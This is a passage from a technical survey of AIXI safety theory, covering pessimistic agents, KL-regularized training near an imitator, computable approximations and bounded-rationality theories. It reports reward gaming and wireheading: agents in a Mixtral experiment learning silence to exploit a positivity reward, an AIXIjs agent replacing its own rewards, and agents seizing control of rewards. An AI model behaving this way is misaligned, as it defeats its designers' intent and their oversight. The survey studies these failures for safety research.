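The proof uses the same idea as the dogmatic prior, where the risk of hell made AIXI obey an arbitrary policy. As long as $E$ has not happened, $\mu_E$ makes the same predictions as the true environment, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. The true environment is unlikely ever to lose most of its weight, so if $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ probably stays among the models the agent considers. While it does, any policy that would immediately cause $E$ for the first time has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses a different policy or calls the mentor.

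Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's policy still does at least about as well as the mentor's in the long run, and that the probability of asking for help goes to 0. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In their example, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives a reward of 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If $w(\mu_E)$ is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone at first, so that the true model would already have a high weight when the agent took over. They have no bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor.

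The guarantee covers only the first occurrence of an event, so it doesn't stop the agent from repeating a disaster that has already happened. It applies equally to beneficial and harmful events. It also requires the agent's hypotheses to include the true environment and a model that detects $E$.

Cohen and Hutter say that computing the agent's exact posterior is intractable in general. A rough approximation could lose the guarantee altogether, because a program that discards unlikely hypotheses to save memory might discard $\mu_E$. The theorem also relies on the separation premise. It covers the effects of the agent's chosen actions, but would not cover, for example, a fire started by its hardware.

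### Staying close to an imitator

Chatbot developers commonly start with a base model that predicts human text, then train it to get more reward while limiting how far its behaviour can move from the base model's. They measure this distance by relative entropy (also called KL divergence), with the new policy in place of the true probabilities and the base policy in place of the hypothesis. A policy that often does something the base policy almost never does will be far from it. Developers hope that an agent close to a model of trustworthy people will not do anything those people would never do.

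Cohen, Bengio and colleagues showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that keeping an agent close to a base policy can fail to keep it close to the trusted people when the base policy only imitates them. Suppose the people never press a certain button, but the imitator can't rule it out and gives it a probability of 1/200. An agent that copies the imitator exactly is at distance 0 from the imitator but at infinite distance from the people, because it sometimes presses a button they never press.

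Their main theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator that uses Solomonoff's prior. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before, and let $U$ be the agent's utility function. Once $E$ occurs, there is a policy that achieves almost the highest possible utility and whose total distance from the imitator is at most about

$$K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big) + d \ \text{ bits}$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest description. The number $v$ is the utility the policy must exceed, $\xi(h)$ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and $d$ is a small constant. The bound does not depend on how long the policy runs or how trustworthy the people were.

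The reason is that any hypothesis about how the people behave can be changed so that they start maximizing $U$ as soon as $E$ happens. The changed hypothesis takes only a few more bits to describe, and it fits the evidence equally well because $E$ has never happened. If the extra length is 20 bits, the imitator has to assign a probability of about one in a million to the people suddenly behaving this way. An agent can make that behaviour certain, and continue it indefinitely, for a total penalty of 20 bits.

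More training data makes the simplest unprecedented event more complex, but this barely helps, because Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem establishes that the policy exists, so it doesn't require an exact planner, but a real agent would still have to find the policy. The outcome would be bad only if very high utility is bad, for example because the agent got it by seizing control of its rewards.

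Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on Mixtral, a language model from 2023. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation, with the base model playing the student. The reward was the positivity of each student reply, as judged by a second model. The agent could move a total of 10 or 20 nats from the base model over the whole conversation. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

The agents learned to say nothing. The student then often said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used up most of the divergence from the base model that the agents were allowed. Staying silent after that added almost none, because the base model by then assigned silence a high probability. With 20 nats, the agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more exchanges. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's transcripts above the 20-nat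 agents' in 88.7% of comparisons, and above the 10-nat agents' in 84.7%.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. If they are right, the agents were further from the human data than from the base model, as the theory predicts. With 10 nats, silence was about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones, and with 20 it was more frequent in the longer ones.

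The experiment supports one part of the argument, that an agent can, with little penalty, push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It did not test whether reward-maximizing policies are simple in general, and the behaviour was unhelpful rather than catastrophic. It involved one task and six trained agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had not learned well enough. Mixtral does not perform exact Bayesian inference, so the hazard does not seem to require an exact posterior.

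The proposed solution replaces the imitator with a pessimistic one, which keeps a set of the most probable hypotheses about the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. If the correct hypothesis is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people would. Any policy within a given distance of this imitator is therefore within the same distance of the people.

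This guarantee holds for any policy, whether a good or bad planner chose it. It requires the correct hypothesis to be in the class, and a low enough threshold for keeping hypotheses in the set. At first, the imitator might often refuse to act, although the probability of asking for help eventually goes to 0. It could also prevent an agent from finding useful actions that no person would take. Nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards an approximation, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility.

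## Computable approximations of AIXI and what they preserve

The safety theorems about AIXI describe an agent that no program can implement exactly. Several programs approximate it, but each gives up something the theorems rely on. How much a program has to give up depends partly on how uncomputable AIXI is.

### Ties between actions

No choice of universal machine makes AIXI computable. Leike proves this by supposing that a program could compute AIXI's choices. Another program could then simulate AIXI and act as an environment that gives a reward of 0 while the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 forever once the agent does anything else. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from its own policy. But this environment is one of AIXI's hypotheses, and its predictions have all been correct, so its weight never falls below its prior weight. AIXI would eventually expect more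 reward from deviating from its policy than from following it, which is a contradiction.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines whether AIXI is at least limit-computable, meaning that a program could make guesses that converge on its choices. It is not limit-computable under Hutter's original definition, which counts rewards only in futures that never end, so an agent can prefer a tiny reward in a world that continues over a reward of 1 in a world that then stops. If rewards count in every future, a program can approximate the value of each action, and the remaining obstacle is ties. When two actions are both worth exactly 0.7, the program's estimates might be 0.701 and 0.699 at one moment and the reverse at the next, and its choice could keep changing forever.

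Allowing a small error solves this. Suppose the program keeps its current choice until another action's estimate is ahead by more than 0.01. Once the estimates have nearly settled, every switch is a real improvement, so the program can switch only finitely many times. Its final choice is within 0.01 of the best. Leike and Hutter proved that a limit-computable version of AIXI exists for any positive error $\varepsilon$. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), they proved the same for a version of the exploring agent BayesExp.

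A limit-computable agent still can't be used in practice, because nobody can tell when its choice is final. Leike constructs a universal machine for which any agent within 1/9 of optimal would have to solve the halting problem. But if the agent already knows its environment, and that environment is computable and never stops producing percepts, an ordinary program can find a policy arbitrarily close to optimal. Most of the uncomputability therefore comes from having to learn about the environment rather than from planning.

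### AIXItl

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter concedes that using AIXI to find the shortest route through a set of towns would replace an NP-complete problem with an uncomputable one. His answer is AIXItl, a computable agent whose programs are at most $l$ bits long and run for at most time $t$ at each step.

AIXItl searches through policies instead of environments. Each candidate $p$ is a program that reads the history and outputs an action together with a number $v_k$, its claimed value. AIXItl accepts the program only if it finds a proof that

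$$v_k \le V_\xi^{p}(h_{<k})$$

for every step $k$ and every history $h_{<k}$. Here $V_\xi^{p}$ is the expected future reward from following $p$ according to the universal mixture. A program may understate its value but never overstate it. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It writes out every possible proof of up to $n$ symbols and keeps the valid ones that show that some program never overstates its value.
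2. It discards any of these programs that are longer than $l$ bits.
3. At each step, it runs all the remaining programs for up to time $t$ and takes the action recommended by the one with the highest claimed value.

*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* gives a computation time of about $n^2 \cdot 2^n$ for the proof search, which happens once, and about $t \cdot 2^l$ for each later step. If $l$ is 100 bits, about the length of a 12-letter word, each step could take $10^{30}$ times as long as running one program. If $l$ is the length of 1,000 letters, the factor is about $10^{2408}$.

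*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes AIXItl as superior to any other agent with the same limits on time and length. This is true only in the sense that AIXItl's claimed value is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof that it doesn't overstate its value. Suppose one program has a true value of 0.9 but a claimed value of only 0.2, a second has a true and claimed value of 0.5, and a third has a true value of 0.95 but no short proof. AIXItl follows the second. It would also pass over an excellent chess program whose author couldn't prove anything about how well it plays.

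Theorems about how AIXI's beliefs change don't carry over to AIXItl, because AIXItl has no posterior. The universal mixture appears only in the statement to be proved about each program, and a new observation changes the programs' input rather than the weight of any hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee for pessimistic agents, for example, requires that a hypothesis about disaster keep its weight until the disaster happens. A program inside AIXItl might weight hypotheses this way, but AIXItl doesn't require it to.

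In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter also considered a limited agent that does keep a posterior. Its mixture includes only environments that a program of at most $l$ bits can compute within time $t$. Planning with this mixture takes about $2^l$ times as long as planning for one such environment, so the agent is no more practical. But its posterior would be exact, and a theorem about posteriors could apply to it if the hypotheses the proof needs fell within these limits.

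AIXItl's need for proofs creates a problem that AIXI doesn't have. Leike describes a universal machine that first spends some time searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If it found one, it would output a value so high that no program could pass the test. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine behaves like an ordinary one. But a proof that some program passes the test would also prove that arithmetic is consistent, and Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. So with this machine AIXItl accepts no programs, however large its limits are. Leike calls AIXItl needlessly complicated, because one can instead stop the limit-computable version of AIXI after a fixed time. This converges to AIXI as the time grows, whereas AIXItl does not.

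### MC-AIXI-CTW

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presented the first approximation of AIXI that could run on an ordinary computer. Its agent, usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the universal mixture with context-tree weighting and exact planning with a random search.

The hypotheses are prediction suffix trees. A tree predicts the next bit by reading the most recent bits backwards until it reaches a leaf, which holds a probability. In one of the paper's examples, a history ending in 10 leads to a leaf that gives the next bit a probability of 0.3 of being 1. The agent learns these probabilities by counting. If a leaf has seen $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, its probability for a 1 is

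$$\frac{b + \frac{1}{2}}{a + b + 1}$$

so after three ones and no zeros it is 0.875. Larger trees get less prior weight, in keeping with AIXI's preference for simplicity.

There are 458,330 trees of depth up to 5, and the number roughly squares with each additional level. Context-tree weighting still averages over all of them exactly. At each node, it averages two probabilities for the data seen there, one computed as if the node were a leaf and the other by multiplying the results from its two branches. A new bit affects only the nodes along one path, so the work per bit grows in proportion to the depth $D$.

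MC-AIXI-CTW therefore has coherent beliefs about what it will see next, and computing them takes little time. This is consistent with coherence being NP-hard in general, because the method is fast only for questions about the next few bits. Finding the exact probability of a complicated logical claim about the next hundred bits could still take exponentially long.

The agent plans by simulating possible futures. In each simulation, it starts from the present, chooses actions that have done well so far or that it has seldom tried, and draws the percepts from its own model. When it reaches a situation new to the search, it acts randomly until the planning horizon. It then averages the total rewards for each available action and takes the action with the highest average. With unlimited simulations, these averages converge to the values exact planning would give. In the Pac-Man task described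 below, an exact search four steps ahead could involve about $10^{31}$ sequences, while the agent trained with 500 simulations per move.

AIXI explores whenever the information is worth it, but MC-AIXI-CTW has a short horizon, so it explores only if the benefit arrives within a few steps. Veness and colleagues therefore made it act randomly some of the time. In the Pac-Man task, it acted randomly on almost every move at first, and still did so on about 37% of moves after 100,000 steps.

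### What the agent learned to do

The table shows how much training and search the agent needed for near-optimal play. Veness and colleagues measured each score as the average reward per step over 5,000 steps without random exploration.

| Task | Training steps | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the goal in a row of four cells, with no useful observations | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
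| Find cheese in a small maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Listen for a tiger, then open the other door | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| The same, but stand up before opening a door | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| Find the corner of a 4 × 4 grid, with no useful observations | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses against a random player | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a predictable player | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
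| Kuhn poker, which uses three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The agent matched or beat two competing general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on all eight tasks. Most of this success came from the learning method. Replacing the tree search with a simpler one that compared only first moves lowered the score on the second tiger task from 3.97 to −0.97, but hardly changed the scores on most of the other tasks.

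The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man in a 17 × 17 maze with four ghosts and about $10^{60}$ possible states. The agent could see only adjacent walls and any food or ghosts in a direct line, and it could smell nearby food. Graphs from Veness and colleagues show the average reward rising with both training and search. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors.

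*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), another account of the work, claims that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved". The theorems support a narrower claim about environments where the next percept depends only on a fixed number of recent steps, the rules never change and no mistake is permanent. In these environments, an agent that plans exactly with a mixture of models of this kind eventually earns almost the best possible average reward. Veness and colleagues admit that their argument for extending this result to the agent they built is not completely rigorous.

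Many simple worlds fall outside these conditions. Each step of Pac-Man takes 26 bits and the trees look back 96 bits, so the agent predicts from about the last four steps. It would probably predict the binary digits of pi no better than by guessing, since they appear random to a method that only counts patterns. AIXI would make a limited number of mistakes and then predict every digit correctly, because a short program generates the digits.

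These results are now mainly of historical interest. By 2015 DQN, which learned from the images on the screen, had reached 75% of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 Atari games. Work on direct approximations of AIXI has continued on a smaller scale. In 2022 Samuel Yang-Zhao and colleagues built an agent that used context trees over features written in formal logic, and tested it on controlling simulated epidemics. A 2023 successor could accept new models from a human operator while running. Other researchers have trained neural networks on the output of universal machines, which allows much richer predictions but gives up the exact posterior.

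Wyeth and Hutter think reflective AIXI may lead to a better approximation, because one version of it is limit-computable exactly, while AIXI is limit-computable only if some error is allowed. They have not turned this into a practical program.

### Which safety results survive

A few simulations deal with safety directly. AIXIjs, which John Aslanides, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter presented in 2017, runs agents related to AIXI in small grid worlds in a web browser. The agents plan with the same kind of tree search as MC-AIXI-CTW, but some of them keep an exact posterior over a short list of possible worlds. In one demonstration, a square in the grid lets the agent replace its rewards with an enormous number, and the agent uses it. This illustrates Ring and Orseau's argument about faked rewards, but it doesn't test whether an agent would discover such an opportunity by itself, because the programmers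 had included the possibility among the agent's hypotheses.

The next table shows what happens to each safety result for AIXI and its relatives in the two approximations. "Broken" means that a step in the original argument fails, whether or not the program is safe. "Inferred" marks a judgement based on the program's design, without a published proof or test. The last three results concern agents of other designs, so for those the table shows whether a version built from the same parts would keep the result.

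| Result | AIXItl | MC-AIXI-CTW |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that can control its inputs fakes its rewards | Unknown (inferred): an accepted program would have to do this and make the highest claim | Unknown (inferred): an AIXIjs agent does it, but with a different way of learning |
| Lowering all rewards can make an agent seek death | Unknown (inferred): the usual definition does not allow negative rewards | Broken (inferred): its model cannot represent percepts stopping |
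| Survival makes the agent confident that it is safe | Broken (inferred): it keeps no estimate of the risk | Broken (inferred): its estimate of the risk is 0 from the start |
| A bad prior can make the agent follow almost any policy | Proved in another form: a bad universal machine can leave it with no programs. Leike says the original problem remains too | Broken (inferred): its prior is fixed, and random exploration tests other actions |
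| A pessimistic agent avoids causing unprecedented events | Broken (inferred): it has no posterior from which to pick the worst likely model | Broken (inferred): its trees soon forget that an event has happened |
| Staying close to a Bayesian imitator permits bad behaviour | Broken (inferred): it gives no probabilities to stay close to | Unknown (inferred): the trees may lack the hypotheses that the proof uses |
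| Staying close to a pessimistic imitator keeps an agent close to the people it imitates | Broken (inferred): it gives no probabilities to stay close to | Broken (inferred): what people do depends on more than a few recent steps |

Leike's remark about bad priors holds because an accepted program's claimed value cannot exceed its value under the mixture. Under the dogmatic prior described earlier, a program that departs from the favoured policy can have a claimed value of at most about 0.09. It therefore loses to any accepted program that follows the policy and has a claimed value above that limit, even if the policy is poor.

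The two results about death do not hold for MC-AIXI-CTW because its probabilities for the next percept always add up to 1, so no probability is missing to represent a chance of death. Every simulated future contains the same number of rewards, so subtracting 1 from every reward does not change how the agent ranks actions. Veness and colleagues added a constant to the rewards to make them all non-negative.

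This removes the incentive to seek death, but it also prevents the agent from taking permanent shutdown into account. If stepping off a cliff stopped the program, the agent would still plan as though more percepts and rewards would follow. In Pac-Man, the designers avoided the problem by making death an ordinary event that deducts 50 points and restarts the game.

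## Theories that count the cost of thinking

Veness and colleagues chose by hand how many futures MC-AIXI-CTW would simulate before each move. AIXI's theory offers no way to choose that number, because it assumes unlimited computation. Since the 1950s, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have developed theories in which thinking uses time or some other resource, and a good agent makes the best use of what it has.

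### Knowing when to stop

Herbert Simon proposed that people set an aspiration level and take the first option that meets it, rather than looking for the best option. He called this satisficing. Suppose offers for a house range from $200,000 to $300,000. A seller with an aspiration level of $280,000 accepts the first offer of at least that amount.

Simon's rule does not determine how high the aspiration level should be. In 1971 I. J. Good proposed a standard that does, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". If waiting for each further offer costs the seller $2,000, the right level is $280,000. The next offer has a 20% chance of exceeding that level, and offers that exceed it do so by $10,000 on average, so the expected gain from waiting is also $2,000.

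The seller needs to know the range of offers and do a calculation, which also takes effort. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that choosing the best computations for a decision is often harder than making the decision itself. A chess program that first worked out exactly which lines were worth examining could run out of time before it examined any.

### The best program for a given machine

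Russell and Subramanian's solution is to judge whole programs instead of single decisions. Let $M$ be a machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs it can run, and $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ the expected utility that program $l$ achieves on that machine in the environments $\mathbf{E}$, including any losses from being slow. A bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

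A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every moment, whether or not any program could find it in time. Bounded optimality compares only programs that the machine can run, so a best one always exists if the machine's memory is finite. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected score at tournament chess. A program that searched every game to the end would lose on time, so it would not be the best.

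In a smaller example, an agent has three decision rules. Rule 1 takes 2 seconds and gives advice worth 0.2, rule 2 takes 5 seconds and gives advice worth 0.5, and rule 3 takes 7 seconds and gives advice worth 0.7. The agent must act at a random moment within the next 10 seconds, and it follows the best advice it has by then.

| Program | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.16 |
| Rule 2 | 0.25 |
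| Rule 3 | 0.21 |
| Rule 1, then rule 2 | 0.25 |
| Rules 1, 2 and 3 in order | 0.25 |

Rule 3 gives the best advice, but there is a 70% chance that time runs out before it finishes. If the agent knew it had 8 seconds, running rule 3 alone would be best and would earn 0.7. The best program therefore depends on the deadline as well as the machine.

Designers who do not know the deadline can compensate with a faster machine. Their program can run the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. The earlier runs waste up to half the time, and the last run may be up to twice as long as necessary. A machine four times as fast makes up for both losses, whatever the deadline is.

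Limits on computation can also change what agents do. In a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a known number of times, unbounded players always defect. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite a 1985 theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are finite automata, which have a fixed number of internal states. If that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, the players can mostly cooperate in equilibrium.

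### Resource rationality

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply the same idea to human psychology. In a 2020 review, *Resource-rational analysis*, they define the best mental strategy $h$ among the set $\mathcal{H}$ that a person's brain can carry out, which in simplified form is

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \big(\mathbb{E}[\text{utility of the result} \mid h] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of thinking} \mid h]\big)$$

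Suppose someone chooses between two options by imagining how things might turn out. Each imagined outcome favours the better option with probability 0.7, the person goes with the majority, and a correct choice is worth 1. If we deduct 0.05 for the effort of imagining each outcome, deciding after one is worth $0.70 - 0.05 = 0.65$. Imagining three would raise the chance of a correct choice to 0.784, but would be worth only 0.634 after the deduction. Deciding after one is therefore the best use of limited thought, though it may look careless. If the deduction fell to 0.01, the best number would be 11.

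Psychologists have used this kind of reasoning to explain why people's estimates stay too close to the number they started from, since each further adjustment takes effort and improves the estimate by less than the one before. The method is to make assumptions about the task and the brain's limits, derive the best strategy, compare it with what people do, and revise the assumptions if the two do not match.

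### A price for leaving the default

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give a formula for the cost of thinking. Their agent starts with a default policy $p_0$, the probabilities with which it would choose each option $x$ if it did not think at all. Thinking changes the default into a new policy $p$, and the cost depends on the relative entropy between the two. The agent solves

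$$\max_p \Big( \mathbb{E}_p[U(x)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, D(p \,\|\, p_0) \Big)$$

where $U(x)$ is the utility of option $x$, the first term is the average utility under $p$, and the relative entropy $D(p \,\|\, p_0)$ is the average under $p$ of the natural logarithm of $p(x)/p_0(x)$. A higher $\beta$ means cheaper thinking. The solution is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(x)\, e^{\beta U(x)}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x} p_0(x)\, e^{\beta U(x)}$$

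This $p$ is optimal because, for any policy $q$, the expression being maximized equals $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta} D(q \,\|\, p)$. The relative entropy $D(q \,\|\, p)$ is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so every other policy gives a lower value.

Suppose two options have utilities 1 and 0, and the default chooses each option half the time. The agent chooses the better option with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta + 1)$, which is 73% if $\beta$ is 1 and 99.3% if $\beta$ is 5. The table shows the value of several policies after subtracting the cost of thinking.

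| How often the agent chooses the better option | Value if $\beta = 1$ | Value if $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the default) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 73% | 0.620 | 0.709 |
| 99.3% | 0.340 | 0.863 |
| 100% | 0.307 | 0.861 |

Certainty isn't worth the computation it requires in either case. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the agent becomes a perfect maximizer, and as $\beta$ approaches 0, it falls back on its default. At intermediate values of $\beta$, the default matters a great deal. If it gave the better option a probability of only 1%, an agent with a $\beta$ of 5 would choose that option 60% of the time.

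Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from three assumptions about the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities: it depends only on probability, the costs of successive steps add up, and less probable results cost more to reach. Picking one of eight equally likely options therefore costs three times as much as picking one of two, because it takes three halvings instead of one.

These assumptions leave out how hard a question is. Suppose an agent has to name a digit of pi, and its default gives each digit from 0 to 9 an equal chance. The cost of naming the right digit is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log 10$ for both the first digit of pi and the 87,653rd, although a program needs far more steps to find the 87,653rd. Ortega and Braun leave the connection between their cost and ordinary measures of time and memory to future work.

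They do connect $\beta$ to the amount of searching an agent does. They prove that the formula with $\beta = n$ and a rule that takes the best of $n$ random samples make almost the same choices when $n$ is large. This is weaker than it sounds, because both rules almost always choose the best option when $n$ is large. In the example with two options and $n = 5$, the sampling rule chooses the better option 96.9% of the time, compared with 99.3% for the formula.

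Another kind of random search can match the formula exactly. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe an agent that draws options from its default and accepts each one with a probability that depends on its utility. In the example with $\beta = 5$, the agent could always accept the better option and accept the worse one with probability $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. It would end up with the better option 99.3% of the time, after about two draws on average. In a simulation with a million policies, the number the agent had to inspect grew roughly in proportion to $\beta$. That number would not grow with the total number of policies if the proportion of good ones stayed the same.

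### The same formula in chatbot training

When developers train a chatbot to get more reward while penalizing its distance from a base model, they commonly maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta} D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for a reply $y$, $\pi$ is the trained model's policy and $\pi_0$ is the base model's. This is Ortega and Braun's problem with the base model as the default, so the best policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$. Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley pointed out in 2022 that the formula also has the form of a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues used it to derive direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on people's choices between replies without a separate reward model.

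The formula predicts when rare behaviour will become common. Suppose the base model gives a certain reply once in a million times, and its reward is 1 point higher than that of every other reply. The best policy gives this reply about once in 6,700 times if $\beta$ is 5, and 99.8% of the time if $\beta$ is 20. The probability reaches one half when $\beta$ is about 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. If the base model never gives a reply, the best policy never gives it either, whatever its reward.

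These are predictions about the best policy, which a network trained for a limited time may not reach. The formula also does not imply that a chatbot limits its computation. Developers use the penalty to keep the text fluent and to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward. A model does about as much computation to produce an unusual word as a common one. A long chain of reasoning uses a lot of computation, but it adds almost nothing to the penalty if the base model would have been likely to write it.

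### Rewards that suit a limited agent

Designers usually reward an agent for what they want it to achieve. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) found in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a limited agent can serve its designers better if it has a different reward.

Sorg and colleagues simulated a bird looking for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. The designers wanted it to eat as many worms as possible. The bird looked a fixed number of steps ahead, and a worm could be up to eight steps away. If the worm was out of range, every action seemed equally good and the bird moved at random. Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions the bird had not recently taken in its current situation, and searched for the best weight to give the bonus. This made the bird explore systematically. The bonus did not help a bird that did no planning or one that already looked eight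 steps ahead, but it helped a lot at planning depths in between, sometimes at least as much as looking two steps further.

In a second experiment, the bird could plan ahead without limit but could not see a worm until it reached the worm's square.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Random | 600 |
| Rewarded only for eating worms | 1 |
| Rewarded for eating, with the exploration bonus | 7,450 |
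| Keeps track of where the worm could be | 11,530 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than chance, perhaps because it assumed that an action it had never tried would change nothing. The best reward weighted the bonus at 0.989 and eating at 0.147, although the designers cared only about eating.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unbounded agent would gain nothing from a reward separate from its designers' goal, because it could pursue that goal directly. They chose a new reward for each planning depth, so they did not test what happens when an agent improves but its reward stays the same. An agent that could rewrite itself to plan better might still keep its exploration bonus after the bonus had stopped helping its designers, as a realistic agent would in the 2016 theorem on self-modification.

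### What a limited observer can learn

An agent that knows every consequence of its beliefs learns nothing from a calculation. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that classical information theory therefore cannot account for programs like AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's training method can be described briefly, but its network contains megabytes of learned information.

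They measure information for an observer with limited computing time. Let $X$ be some data and $P$ a program that can both state the probability of any outcome and generate random samples within time $T$. The observer's best model $P^*$ is the program that minimizes

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits. The length of $P^*$ is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure this observer can learn. The second term, calculated for $P^*$, is the time-bounded entropy, which is what remains unpredictable.

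A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. If the seed has 256 bits and the string has a million, the string has only 256 bits of entropy for an observer with unlimited computation. For an observer limited to fast programs, it has almost a million bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity. The theorem behind this example assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

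Finzi and colleagues also trained networks to predict cellular automata, which are rows of cells that repeatedly change according to their neighbours' states. Each network saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict its state 48 steps later. The networks soon learned Wolfram's rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, but made no progress on rule 30, whose output looks random. They kept improving on rule 54, so it had the highest epiplexity of the three, although all three rules take the same small number of bits to write down.

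Finzi and colleagues prove that no fast model of a one-way function can both predict it correctly and satisfy Bayes' theorem, as coherence requires. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, as multiplying two large primes is believed to be. If a model correctly predicts the output $y$ from the input $x$, then by Bayes' theorem, once it sees $y$, it should give probability only to inputs that produce $y$. It can easily check whether a given input does so, but to sample from this distribution it would have to find one, which means reversing the function. The older NP-hardness results about coherence apply to worst cases, whereas a one-way function is hard to reverse for almost every input.

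The order of the data can also affect how much a network learns. When Finzi and colleagues put the final position of a chess game before its moves, the data was harder for networks to predict than in the usual order, but with enough computation the networks learned more structure from it.

These measurements are estimates. The quicker method adds up how far the network's loss is above its final level throughout training. It is not rigorous, and it usually gives figures several times larger than a slower, more careful method. Epiplexity measures how much structure a network learns, but that structure may not be useful for another task.

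### Fitted costs and unreachable optima

A theory that includes a penalty for thinking can explain any behaviour if researchers choose the penalty after seeing the behaviour. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct an objective that makes any given policy optimal. Under their formula, any policy $p$ that gives every option a positive probability is optimal if $U(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$. Shah's example of a twitching robot raises the same problem for expected utility.

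The formula makes testable predictions if researchers fix the default, $\beta$ and the utilities in advance. In the example with two options and a $\beta$ of 1, doubling the difference in utility should raise the probability of choosing the better option from 73% to 88%. Adding a third option should not change the ratio between the probabilities of the first two. Critics have attacked such models of human choice for this property. Ortega and Braun reply that a new option might change the default or $\beta$. That could be true, but without a rule for how they change, the formula no longer predicts the ratio. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) cites a related point by the economist Christopher Sims, that defining costs by information does not explain where the costs come from, which matters more to a psychologist than to an economist.

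Under bounded optimality, the designers rather than the agent have to find the agent's best program. The number of programs that fit in 8 megabytes has about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve except for simple kinds of program. Ortega and Braun note that an agent trying to optimize under its own constraints would face a harder problem than a perfectly rational agent. They suggest that the agent should search at random until its resources run out, and that only an observer needs the formula. This removes the regress, but the formula then only describes the agent's choices and doesn't help the agent make them.

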